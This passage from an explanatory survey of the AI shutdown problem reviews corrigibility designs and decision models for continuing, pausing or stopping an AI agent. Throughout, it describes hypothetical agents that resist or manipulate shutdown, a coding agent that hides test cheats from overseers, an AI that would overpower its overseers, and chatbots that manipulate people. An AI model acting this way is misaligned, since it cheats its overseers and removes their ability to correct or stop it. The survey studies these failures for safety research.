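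Thornley's later proposal drops the usual assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent may prefer one 50-step run to another, but it has no preference between a 50-step run and a 100-step run. Shutdown changes the length of a run, so the agent has no reason to give up anything to make shutdown come earlier or later.

This differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a dollar to the salary, but someone who can't decide between a career in law and a career in music is unlikely to choose one for an extra dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap. Utility indifference depends on an exact balance, which the agent has to restore whenever its prospects change, while a preferential gap remains when either option improves slightly.

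Thornley and several co-authors designed a training reward to produce such an agent. The agent repeats the same short task in a series of runs and can influence how long each run lasts. The reward for each run depends on how well the agent did compared with the best possible result for a run of that length, and it shrinks if the agent has already chosen that length in the series.

In a simplified version, a series has two runs, each worth 1 if the agent does the task perfectly, but the second reward is halved if the agent chooses the same length again. An agent that always chooses the long run earns 1.5. An agent that chooses by coin toss repeats a length half the time and earns 1.75 on average. If the agent can't remember its earlier runs, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do the task as well as it can. The designers treat this random choice as evidence that the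 agent prefers neither length. That inference is reasonable within the training tasks, but the agent could still prefer one length in other situations.

Hudson objects that the method can reduce performance and that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. The second objection could matter if, for example, an overseer orders the agent to stop at noon and there is one chance in a million that the order fails. The agent compares its plans separately for each length, so when it considers runs that last until evening, it assumes the order has failed. It might then spend its last minutes preparing for the evening instead of handing over its work. A defender could answer that the agent still has no reason to make the failure more likely, which was the main purpose of the design. That seems right, though an agent that stops on time may still use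 the time before then badly.

### Ranked safety values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all the conditions for corrigibility in every setting. The difficult settings are ones where the agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward, or reach disasters that the reward mistakenly counts as good. Nayebi's alternative has five separate scores, in descending order of weight:

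1. Deference, which is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down.
2. Access to the off switch, which the agent must leave unchanged.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution, which falls as the agent's actions remove future options.
5. The ordinary task.

The weights prevent the task score from outweighing the safety scores. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the five weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. The agent loses 20 points if it acts without approval, because its deference score falls from +1 to −1. The most it could gain in return is 12 from truthfulness, 5 from caution and 2 from the task, a total of 19. It therefore waits for approval, even if the task score is completely wrong.

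A trained agent would learn these scores imperfectly, so Nayebi also limits how often it can go wrong. In a single round, the probability that it acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

C × (ε<sub>ctrl</sub> + 4ε<sub>model</sub>)

Here ε<sub>model</sub> is the largest error in the combined score, ε<sub>ctrl</sub> is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and C shrinks as the safety margins widen. With the weights above, C is 3.2 if the relevant caution penalty is half its maximum. If both errors are 0.01, the limit is 3.2 × 0.05, or 16%. This guarantee is weak even though an error of 0.01 is very small for a combined score that can vary by as much as 46 points.

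The 2025 version's guarantee for tasks with many rounds covers very few agents. It requires every safety margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ). M is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible task score, and γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Under the formulas for the margins, M is more than five times the smallest margin, whatever weights the designer picks. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/11, so the agent hardly plans ahead. (Holtman's simulated agent used 0.9.) Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but this can't fix the problem, because wider gaps also raise M. The accompanying guarantee of net benefit to people is even narrower, because it holds only if the agent makes no errors and the task score is at its maximum in every round.

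Soares and colleagues had already objected to designs that add explicit penalties for deception, because an agent with a reason to mislead people will look for ways to do it that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Nayebi's weights address part of this objection, since no task reward can outweigh a lie that the truthfulness score registers. But the score measures only whether each sentence is true, and an agent can mislead people with true sentences. Nayebi accepts that the remaining risk depends on how well engineers can measure each of the five things.

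In the version published in 2026, Nayebi improves one of these measurements by comparing the effects of the agent's action with what would have happened if it had done nothing, rather than with a world in which nothing changes. He also proposes penalising the agent for changing its own values or its own chance of being switched off.

This agent always waits for approval, so a wrong objective can do harm only if somebody approves a harmful action. This gives more protection than utility indifference, but a person must review every action. Nayebi also proves that an agent can satisfy the single-step conditions for corrigibility and still do more harm than good. In the laboratory, this would happen if the agent waited for approval and a tired engineer approved a repair with a security hole.

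### Making refusal free and then unattractive

Hudson's transformation first lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal at no loss to itself, so the agent has no reason to put effort into preventing such requests. The transformation then removes the agent's reason to refuse them.

It does this by giving each action a new score, equal to what the action would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused all updates. The agent receives this score whether it accepts or refuses an update, plus a small bonus for accepting. It receives the whole reward as soon as it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no future reward to protect by staying on.

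The table applies this to the coding agent, with a bonus of 1. As before, hiding the cheats gives the agent 2 fewer passes and cuts the chance of a shutdown request from 10% to 1%.

| Choice | Original goal | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave cheats visible, refuse shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Leave cheats visible, accept shutdown | 90 | 101 |
| Hide cheats, refuse shutdown | 98 | 98 |
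| Hide cheats, accept shutdown | about 97 | 99 |

The agent's best choice is now to leave the cheats visible and accept shutdown. Nayebi's impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns agents that care about later rewards.

Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance before someone requests an update. The second claim assumes that the rest of the world responds to the agent's actions, not its goal. If the agent could block updates without losing anything, it would have no reason not to, so engineers have to make sure that tampering always makes it lose something. An extension covers agents that the first agent creates, but it relies on a list of actions that would create uncorrectable agents, and Hudson doesn't give a complete way to identify those actions.

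In a realistic task, nobody could calculate what every action would achieve after a refusal, so part of the system would have to learn to predict it. A predictor trained for accuracy may steer the agent towards actions whose outcomes are easy to predict. Hudson proposes making two predictors compete in a zero-sum game, so that neither gains by influencing the agent's choice.

Hudson also warns that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request an update, and that it may prevent a shutdown as a side effect of something else it does. In the table, the agent earns its highest score by cheating openly. An overseer who reads the logs can see this, but the cheating continues if nobody reads them.

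### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. An agent with free access to its off button would press it immediately and be useless, so people would block its access until it had done some work.

The obstacle between an agent and its shutdown button can also serve as an alarm. Engineers who fear that an agent will learn to hack could lock its button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the agent acquired that skill, it would use it to shut itself down, and the shutdown would alert the engineers. The laboratory could also put a button just outside the sandbox, so that an escaped agent would switch itself off. Each alarm detects only the ability needed to get past its obstacle.

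Goldstein and Robinson see another advantage in shutdown as a goal, which is that the agent can finish it. Once the agent has shut down, it can't do anything further. An agent that has to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep using resources to check its count or make spares.

Soares and colleagues identified the obvious danger that an agent which gains from being shut down may threaten or harm people until they press the button. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks. They argue that the agent would usually do better to make a reasonable attempt at shutdown than to fight people first, since fighting could lead them to block its goal. If people notice that it is trying to overpower them, they can let it shut down. This is a good answer when people notice in time and are willing to lose the agent's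 work. It is less convincing when they depend on that work, because they then have a reason to keep refusing to shut it down.

Training could also produce a goal slightly different from the intended one. An agent that learned to value pressing the button, rather than being off, might disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. An agent that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy them all. Goldstein and Robinson admit that their design doesn't help with an agent that behaves well during tests in order to get released.

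The design replaces the agent's final objective, but people still have to decide when the agent has done enough work to be shut down. If the laboratory used its test suite to decide, the agent would still have a reason to rewrite a failing test, since cheating might be the quickest way to get shut down.

### The price of evading the override

Clark's argument in *The Veto Variable* helps explain why even an agent with a good objective might need a design that makes it accept shutdown, though he doesn't offer one. He treats people's power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, and asks how much it would give up to reduce that disadvantage.

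Suppose an AI is certain that its goal is the total welfare of 8 billion people, and that 80 of those people can override it. Gaining control of the 80 by reducing their welfare to zero would lower total welfare by only about one part in 100 million, so a slightly larger expected gain elsewhere would make this worthwhile. The calculation assumes that the AI adds up welfare person by person and sees no value in being corrected. Clark's argument also doesn't apply to agents with Thornley's incomplete preferences, because it assumes an agent can place every outcome on a single scale.

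Clark concludes that developers should ensure an agent loses little by accepting the override and a lot by evading it. The formal designs reduce the loss needed to deter evasion. In the coding example, an agent with ordinary payoffs hides its cheats unless hiding them would lose it more than about 9 passes. Under utility indifference or Hudson's transformation, any loss is enough to stop it.

### What happens before anyone presses the button

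In Carey's example, a single sign error made a machine choose a disastrous option and ignore the order to stop. A machine built to one of these designs could have the same error in its ordinary objective and still stop, as long as the error didn't affect the part that handles shutdown. The laboratory's agent would no longer become less willing to stop merely because it had become more confident, so the 200 trials would not go out of date for that reason. The engineers would still have to show that training had produced the kind of agent the proofs describe.

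But the agent still works toward the wrong objective. Utility indifference, Holtman's layer and Hudson's transformation all make the agent choose its ordinary actions as if no shutdown were coming, so it pursues a bad goal as hard as it would without an off switch and doesn't prepare for an interruption. For example, Holtman's simulated agent spent its last step before the button press improving a petrol assembly line that it never used. Thornley's agent also pursues its goal as well as it can within a run of any given length.

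Suppose the coding agent makes 100 repairs a day, one in 50 opens a serious security hole, and the engineers take three days to notice. By then, customers' software has about six holes. An agent that stops as soon as the engineers ask won't add more, but those six will still be there. To reduce that number, the engineers would have to find the holes sooner or let the agent make fewer repairs before somebody checks them.

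## Conditions that hold for every design

An agent that stops every time its engineers ask can still leave customers with six security holes. A laboratory whose agent accepts shutdown therefore needs to know what else must be true for running it to be better than switching it off. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) answer this with conditions that describe only how the system and its overseer behave. The conditions therefore apply to any design, including a machine that is unsure of its objective and one that is indifferent to shutdown.

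### Obedience, vigilance and caution

One example is a very capable chatbot that its developers have trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Some people would benefit from continuing the conversation and others from ending it. The chatbot can keep someone talking by steering the conversation so that they never ask it to stop. It can also ignore a request to stop, perhaps by opening a new chat window.

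In the model, the system acts, the person either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the system acts again. It counts as shut down only if any helpers it has created have stopped too. The outcome is worth U to the person, on a scale where 0 is whatever level people regard as neutral. Carey and Everitt then define three conditions:

- The system is obedient if it is certain to shut down whenever the person requests it, even in situations where they wouldn't normally make the request.
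- The person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, the expected value of U is lower with the system running than with it shut down.
- The system is cautious if the expected value of U, supposing it shuts down, is at least 0.

Caution deals with dependence, in which even a vigilant person leaves a faulty system on because it has become indispensable. Caution also covers damage the system does before it stops, because that damage lowers the value of the outcome even after a shutdown.

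If all three conditions hold, running the system is at least as good on average as shutting it down, and the average result is at least neutral. The proof is short. In situations where the evidence makes continuing look worse, the person requests shutdown and the system stops, so the result is the same as shutting down. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over both kinds of situation gives

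E[U] ≥ E[U if the system shuts down] ≥ 0

The first inequality follows from obedience and vigilance, and the second follows from caution. The argument doesn't depend on the system's objective or its reason for obeying.

The guarantee covers only the average result, and it allows some behaviour that people would object to. Carey and Everitt mention a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might still leave it running, because the benefit of the cure outweighs the harm of the manipulation.

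### What the 200 trials tested

In the laboratory's 200 trials, the engineers decided when to press the button, and the agent stopped every time. This is evidence of the agent's obedience, although a perfect record over 200 trials is compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%. The trials didn't test the engineers' vigilance, because nobody had to notice anything wrong before pressing the button.

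Suppose the agent always obeys and delivers repairs in batches. In this example, the numbers are invented: 70% of batches are sound and worth 10 each, while the other 30% contain a hidden cheat and are worth −50 each to the customer. Stopping a batch before delivery is worth 0.

| What the overseer does | Vigilant? | Average value per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only that the tests passed, and lets every batch through | No | −8 |
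| Sees only that the tests passed, and stops every batch | Yes | 0 |
| Reads logs that reveal each cheat, and stops those batches | Yes | 7 |

The definition of vigilance uses the agent's actual behaviour, whatever the overseer believes about it. With this evidence, she would have to stop every batch to count as vigilant. She may still be blameless if she lets them all through, since she can't tell good batches from bad ones and may not know that 30% contain cheats. With the logs, she can be vigilant while getting some work out of the agent.

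If only 10% of batches contained cheats, letting everything through would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 per batch. An overseer who did so would count as vigilant in this sense, even though every cheat would reach a customer.

Vigilance depends on the agent as well as the overseer. An engineer who is vigilant with the present agent may not be vigilant with a successor that hides its work better, so the laboratory would have to check vigilance again after retraining the agent or changing the overseer.

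Real overseers also become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them to act, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article about interrupting AI agents. Their attention costs money too, because a laboratory has to pay somebody to read the logs. Garber and colleagues assume that human feedback is free, and report that the main results about the original off-switch game depend on this assumption.

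Rules that require an off switch don't settle this. Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, which *The Law of Stop* discusses, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to halt them "in a safe state". It covers obedience and part of caution, but a company could comply by providing a working button that its overseer never has reason to consider pressing.

The laboratory could test the overseer's vigilance by planting cheats in ordinary work and counting how many she stops. She shouldn't know she is being tested, since people watch more carefully when they expect something to happen.

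### What a lapse in vigilance can cost

Carey and Everitt also prove a converse. If there is any chance that the person will fail to request shutdown when they should, then some utility function makes running the system arbitrarily worse than stopping it. They construct this function by keeping everyone's behaviour the same and lowering the value of only the outcomes in which the system kept running when the person should have stopped it, so each failure to stop it does more harm.

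Suppose the overseer who reads the logs misses one cheat in 100. If a missed cheat causes a loss of 50, the average value of a batch falls only from 7 to 7 − 0.3 × 0.01 × 50 = 6.85. If it lets a thief into a bank's accounts and causes a loss of 10,000, the average falls to −23. The agent is no longer worth running once the loss exceeds about 2,300. A more careful overseer would raise that figure, but a large enough loss would still exceed it.

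This result shows that nobody can guarantee a good average outcome for every possible utility function unless vigilance is perfect. It doesn't follow that a small lapse is likely to be disastrous. A laboratory that can cap its losses doesn't need such a guarantee. An overseer who misses one cheat in 100 may be good enough in a sealed sandbox, where the possible losses are small, but may not be once the agent works on real payment systems. Carey and Everitt accept that perfect vigilance is a strict requirement, and they leave open when existing methods come close enough to it to be safe.

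### When people change their minds

So far the person's values have stayed fixed, but people usually want a corrigible system because they can't state their values exactly or may revise them. Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed a property called non-obstruction to capture this. A system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if turning it on leaves people no worse off for any goal in the set. The laboratory might want fast repairs this year and secure ones next year. If its agent is non-obstructive for both goals, the engineers lose nothing by switching it on before choosing between them.

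Turner suggested that non-obstruction is the underlying reason for wanting corrigibility, and Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it. Carey and Everitt proved a version of this. A system is obedient and keeps the person vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values and behaviour that doesn't undermine their vigilance. Caution remains a separate requirement because their version compares running the system only with shutting it down. An indispensable system can therefore count as non-obstructive, since shutting it down would be worse, even if people would have been better off never turning it on.

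A system might instead shut itself down whenever it should, without waiting for a request. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment. It is attractive when nobody can watch the system all the time, and combined with caution it also guarantees a result that is at least neutral on average. But it gives people less control. In one version of the chatbot example, the chatbot manipulates the person into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It still shuts down whenever it should, but if the person came to care only about being obeyed, running it would be worth −1 to them and shutting it down would be worth 0.

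This approach also makes the outcome depend on the machine's understanding of people. In another example, a person wants one of three things, and a machine that learns from people can distort the person's answer and then correct for the distortion. The machine does very well if it is right about how its manipulation changes the answer, but averages −2/3 if it is wrong. A machine that did what the person asked without manipulating them would get 2/3 either way.

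### Asking for shutdown only in stated circumstances

Safety under every possible change of values is a lot to demand. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, proposes a weaker requirement. In circumstances that developers specify, the agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent requests. Otherwise it should pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the usual ban on causing shutdown because it might be good if an agent whose actions were about to lead to catastrophe encouraged people to stop it.

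Thorstad focuses mainly on cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He argues that nobody has yet shown that it would be hard to build an agent that accepts shutdown in those cases. Staying on may help an agent achieve a particular goal, but agents can have many goals, and a catastrophe would set back a lot of them.

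He also thinks that Thornley's theorems leave out the request. They describe an agent deciding whether to interfere with its button before anyone has told it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might shut down when urgently asked to, because the request is evidence that carrying on is dangerous. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer complying to refusing, and that preference would violate one of the theorems' conditions.

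Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. He replies that, under this assumption, an agent trained not to steal garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone than to steal it, but modern systems generalise better than that.

These are good objections to the claim that resistance to shutdown is almost inevitable. They are less useful to a laboratory that wants to continue, because it needs evidence that its own agent will stop, not just weaknesses in the argument that it won't. Thorstad's reply to Thornley also assumes that the agent will draw the right conclusion from a request or care about people's wishes. The machine with the sign error in Carey's earlier paper treated the order to stop as evidence and carried on. A laboratory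 that suspects its agent cares only about passing tests can't assume that the agent also cares about being told to stop.

Restricting the circumstances does make a guarantee easier to obtain. Nayebi proves that no program can work out, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions for corrigibility. An agent might do nothing until some other program finishes and then misbehave, so predicting its behaviour would require predicting whether that program will ever finish, and no method can do this for all programs. Nayebi shows that the obstacle disappears if the check covers only a limited number of steps. (Nor does the result prevent anyone from proving something about one particular design.)

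The laboratory could therefore ask for something fairly modest that engineers can test, such as an agent that stops on request during its next 1,000 repairs if it has edited a test or opened a file of passwords. But the list of circumstances would have to include the harm the engineers are worried about, and six security holes are much less serious than an existential catastrophe. Somebody would also have to notice that the agent should stop and ask it to, because otherwise Thorstad's agent, like all the others, may carry on.

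He also objects that designs aimed at a very general guarantee can make agents less useful. He illustrates this with a grid world in which an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps. Ordinary agents often learn to press it and collect both coins. An agent trained by the method that Thornley helped to develop would choose at random between the short and long runs, however many coins the long run offered, and would get a perfect score on the method's measure of usefulness. The method's developers acknowledge this. The loss of usefulness might be small for a coding agent whose engineers set its working hours, but much larger for one that has to decide whether to spend another week on a difficult repair.

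### What each approach still needs

Carey and Everitt used their definitions to check several designs. Utility indifference leads the agent to stop on request under certain assumptions, including that the agent can still obey after its first action and that indifference keeps the overseer vigilant. In one of their examples, the assumption about vigilance fails. An indifferent agent manipulates its overseer because doing so increases its ordinary reward, and then obeys whatever request it receives. The manipulated overseer sometimes fails to ask for shutdown, so the average result is −1/4, compared with 0 for shutting down. The variant in which the agent ignores its own influence on the button avoids creating helpers that won't stop, but it also fails in this example.

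They also propose their own design, an agent that maximises any reward it is given, subject to the constraints that it is obedient and cautious and keeps the person vigilant. This works by definition if some course of action meets the constraints. They admit that the agent would need to know what people value to tell whether the person was being vigilant. If it knew that, it could simply pursue those values.

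Other designs separate stopping from the task more completely. Nayebi's agent waits for approval no matter how often its overseer makes mistakes or what either of them knows that the other doesn't. But to prove that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, and he takes the last step of the proof from Carey and Everitt's theorem. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the person sends a shutdown instruction along with her preferences about the task, and neither may affect how the agent ranks the other. A mistake about the task then shouldn't weaken the shutdown instruction, but she still has to know when to send it.

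In the table, the columns on the objective and on the machine's model of people concern only whether the system stops when asked.

| Approach | Must the objective be nearly right? | Must the machine's model of people be right? | Who has to notice the error? | What covers harm before shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the objective from people | No, but the machine must give the right one some probability | Yes | The machine, or the overseer while the machine still defers | Waiting for approval, while the machine still defers |
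| Corrigibility as the only goal | The learned goal must be close to corrigibility | Well enough to tell what the overseer wants now | The overseer, with the agent's help | Any warnings the agent gives |
| Utility indifference, Hudson's transformation, or no preference between long and short runs | No | No | The overseer | Nothing in the design |
| Holtman's safety layer | No, unless the objective rewards disabling the button | No | The overseer | Nothing in the design |
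| Nayebi's ranked values | The task score needn't be, but the safety scores must | No | The overseer, before each action | Approval, and a penalty for removing future options |
| Shutdown as the only goal | The learned goal must be close to shutdown | Partly, since it has to expect threats to fail | The overseer, helped by obstacles that act as alarms | Alarms for particular abilities |
| Carey and Everitt's constraints | The values that define vigilance and caution must be | Yes | The overseer, whom the agent keeps vigilant | The caution constraint |

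Whether the laboratory may continue therefore depends partly on how it made the agent accept correction. If the agent learns its objective from people, a wrong objective or a wrong model of people can make it less likely to let them switch it off, so the laboratory would need evidence about both. If the laboratory used utility indifference instead, it could tolerate a much worse objective, but it would need evidence that training had produced an indifferent agent.

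The other requirements are the same for every design. Somebody, in most designs the overseer, has to recognise harmful behaviour in time. Stopping the agent has to be safe, and the harm it does before then has to be small enough to accept. A better way of making the agent obey won't help if the laboratory can't meet these requirements. Where they are met, a simple arrangement may be enough, such as an engineer who reads the logs and can cut the power to an agent that can't leave its sandbox.

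## Decision models for going on, waiting or stopping

How reliable a safety measure has to be depends on what the laboratory could gain and lose at its next step.

### A break-even rule

Let *h* be the chance that the objective proves harmful at the next step, and *r* the chance that the measure then works. If the objective does no harm, the laboratory gains *B*. An error that the measure catches costs *c*, and an error that it misses costs *L*. Stopping is worth 0, and continuing is worth on average

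(1 − *h*)*B* − *h*[*rc* + (1 − *r*)*L*]

Continuing is therefore at least as good as stopping when

*r* ≥ [*hL* − (1 − *h*)*B*] / [*h*(*L* − *c*)]

In an invented case, the chance of harm is 20%, the benefit and the cost of a caught error are both 1, and an uncaught error costs 1,000. The measure then has to work with probability 199.2/199.8, or about 0.997. It can fail in at most 3 of every 1,000 cases in which the objective proves harmful. (The sum about the climber was similar, except that the bystander couldn't stop the climb.)

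The *r* in this rule covers the overseer as well as the switch. If she misses one cheat in 100, *r* can't exceed 0.99 however dependable the switch is. Because *r* is the chance that the measure works when the objective is harmful, trials on an agent that had no reason to resist may overstate it.

### What 200 clean trials prove

If a switch works with probability *r*, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is *r*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *r* is 0.985, the chance of 200 successes in a row is about 5%. The laboratory's record of 200 successes therefore supports a reliability of at least 0.985 at 95% confidence, because a lower reliability would make that record even less likely. To support the required 0.997 at the same confidence, the engineers need about 1,000 trials without a failure, or about 1,600 if the switch fails once.

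That standard is strict. Someone who only wants the best average result could accept a weaker one, based on the failure rate they should expect given the evidence. If they began by treating every value of *r* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, after 200 clean trials they should expect a failure rate of 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. That is still too high, but 331 clean trials would bring it down to 0.3%. Engineers with good reason to trust the design could start from a more favourable assumption and need fewer trials.

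Both calculations treat the trials as independent. Pressing the button 1,000 times during the same easy repair adds little evidence after the first few presses, since whatever made the agent stop the first time will probably make it stop again. The trials have to vary in the same ways as the real work.

### When the results may not transfer

Now add a 5% chance that the test results don't transfer to the next step, in which case the measure fails. Even if it would otherwise work perfectly, *r* is only 0.95, and continuing is worth

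0.8 − 0.2 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000) = −9.4

More trials cannot change this, because the 5% doubt is about whether such trials are relevant. With these stakes, continuing is justified only if that doubt is at most 0.3%, even after a perfect record.

It could reduce the doubt by running trials in the new conditions while limiting the agent's permissions, so that a failure would do little harm. It could also add a separate power cut as a second measure. If the power cut also has a 5% chance of failing, and the two failures are independent, both fail only 0.25% of the time, which is low enough. But a 0.1% chance of a single problem defeating both measures would raise the total to about 0.35%, which is too high. An agent that hid its cheating well would defeat both, since nobody would know to use either.

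### When a weak measure is enough

The next table gives the smallest acceptable value of *r* for other stakes, with the benefit and the loss from a caught error both fixed at 1.

| Loss from an uncaught error | 1% chance of harm | 5% chance of harm | 20% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No measure needed | No measure needed | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.982 | 0.997 |
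| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.99998 | 0.999997 |

If the laboratory were sure that its results would transfer, its 200 trials would be enough to justify continuing with a loss of 1,000 and a 5% chance of harm. Given the 5% chance that they won't transfer, the trials support only about a 0.94 probability that the safety measures will work. That would be enough if the chance of harm were 1%, but not if it were 5%.

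The laboratory may find it easier to reduce the possible loss than to improve the switch. Suppose keeping the agent away from payment systems cuts the loss from 1,000 to 10. A switch that works two times in three is then good enough, even if the chance of harm is 20%, and the engineers don't need to run another 800 trials.

With these figures, no safety measure can justify continuing if the chance of harm is above 50%. Even with a measure that caught every error, the losses from the caught errors would exceed the expected benefit.

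### Waiting before an irreversible step

So far the choice has been between continuing and stopping for good, but the laboratory could also wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that waiting before an irreversible decision has a value of its own. Someone who builds on a wild valley can't make it wild again, so if better information is on its way, leaving the valley alone for now and keeping the choice open is worth something even to a person who doesn't mind risk.

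Publishing the agent's weights would be such a step for the laboratory. Suppose publication gains 10 if the objective is harmless, which has a probability of 80%, and loses 30 if it isn't. Publishing today is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average, so it is better than never publishing. But if a year of study would reveal whether the objective is harmful, and the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

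The advantage of waiting disappears if either condition is missing. If the study would reveal nothing, waiting is worth 7.2 − 6 = 1.2, less than the 2 from publishing today. If the developer could withdraw the weights at the first sign of trouble and limit the loss to 3, publishing today would be worth 7.4, more than the 7.2 from waiting.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this idea to the spread of AI through an economy. In its model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, after which some of the industries using it can't switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely.

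The model's numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The example assumes that half of the industries that have adopted the new technology cannot give it up, and that the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Under the best plan, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

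By this formula, a better technology takes longer to adopt fully because the possible damage grows with its power. When growth is faster, the least dangerous industries start adopting it sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones finish later.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because each firm counts only part of the damage it might cause. A laboratory can make the same mistake with the break-even rule. If it would have to pay only a hundredth of a loss of 1,000, it may enter 10 for *L* and conclude that a measure that works two times in three is enough. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until it has proved reasonably safe. The laboratory could similarly have its agent repair games for some time before letting it work on payment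 software.

They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, particularly that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

### When only running the system gives information

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a two-period model in which people can discover that a technology is harmful only by using it. The more widely they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to find out before the second.

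For example, suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful technology does damage of 4 per period, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, full use would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below 25%.

If the chance of harm is 30% and people can abandon the technology once it proves harmful, full use in the first period loses 0.2 on average but shows whether the technology is safe. There is a 70% chance that it is safe, in which case using it again is worth 0.9, so this adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 on average. Starting is therefore worth 0.43 overall, while waiting is worth nothing because people learn nothing from it. With the other figures unchanged, trying the technology is better than waiting as long as the chance of harm is below about 39%.

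If people can't reduce their use later, the effect of learning depends on how optimistic they were to begin with. At a 20% chance of harm, they would adopt the technology fully if they had no chance to learn. Since they can learn, they do best to start at about 69% of full use. At 26%, they would not adopt it at all without learning, but with learning they should start at about 47%. (Two formulas in the 2024 manuscript don't follow from the payoffs it describes, so these figures come from the payoffs.)

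Gans's model supports letting the laboratory continue in its sandbox. A working off switch makes early mistakes easier to reverse, and the engineers may have no other way to learn how the agent cheats. The argument fails at a point of no return. The model assumes that people can limit their use of the technology so that it can do only a little harm, and a laboratory with a very capable agent may not have that choice.

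Gans also discusses when people can learn enough about a technology without putting it into use, as they do when they test drugs before sale. Laboratory results carry over only if the process works the same way outside the laboratory. He thinks this is harder to ensure when an AI system affects how people behave. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have broader effects after release.

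### Growth, longer lives and extinction

Economists have also asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

In this model, a year of life is worth a multiple of yearly consumption, which Jones puts at about 6 for the United States today. At a yearly risk of 1%, the cost of continuing is 6% of consumption and the benefit is 10%, so people should continue. At a risk of 2%, the cost rises to 12%, and they should stop at once.

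Even in the 1% case, people should stop eventually, because a year of life becomes more valuable as they grow richer. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Under one standard assumption (logarithmic utility), they should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 55 times as much consumption. If extra consumption loses its value faster, at a rate many economists find more realistic, they should use it for only 4.5 years and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

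In another version of the model, the extinction risk is a single gamble at the start. Under the more cautious of those two assumptions, the gamble is worth taking if the risk is below 4.9%. If the AI would also halve the ordinary death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument about longer lives further. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

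(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The arithmetic is right, but it treats a 3% chance of living 1,400 years as slightly better than a certainty of living 40. Few people would accept that gamble for themselves, let alone for everybody else. Bostrom's more complicated models allow for such reluctance, and he still concludes that high risks are often worth taking.

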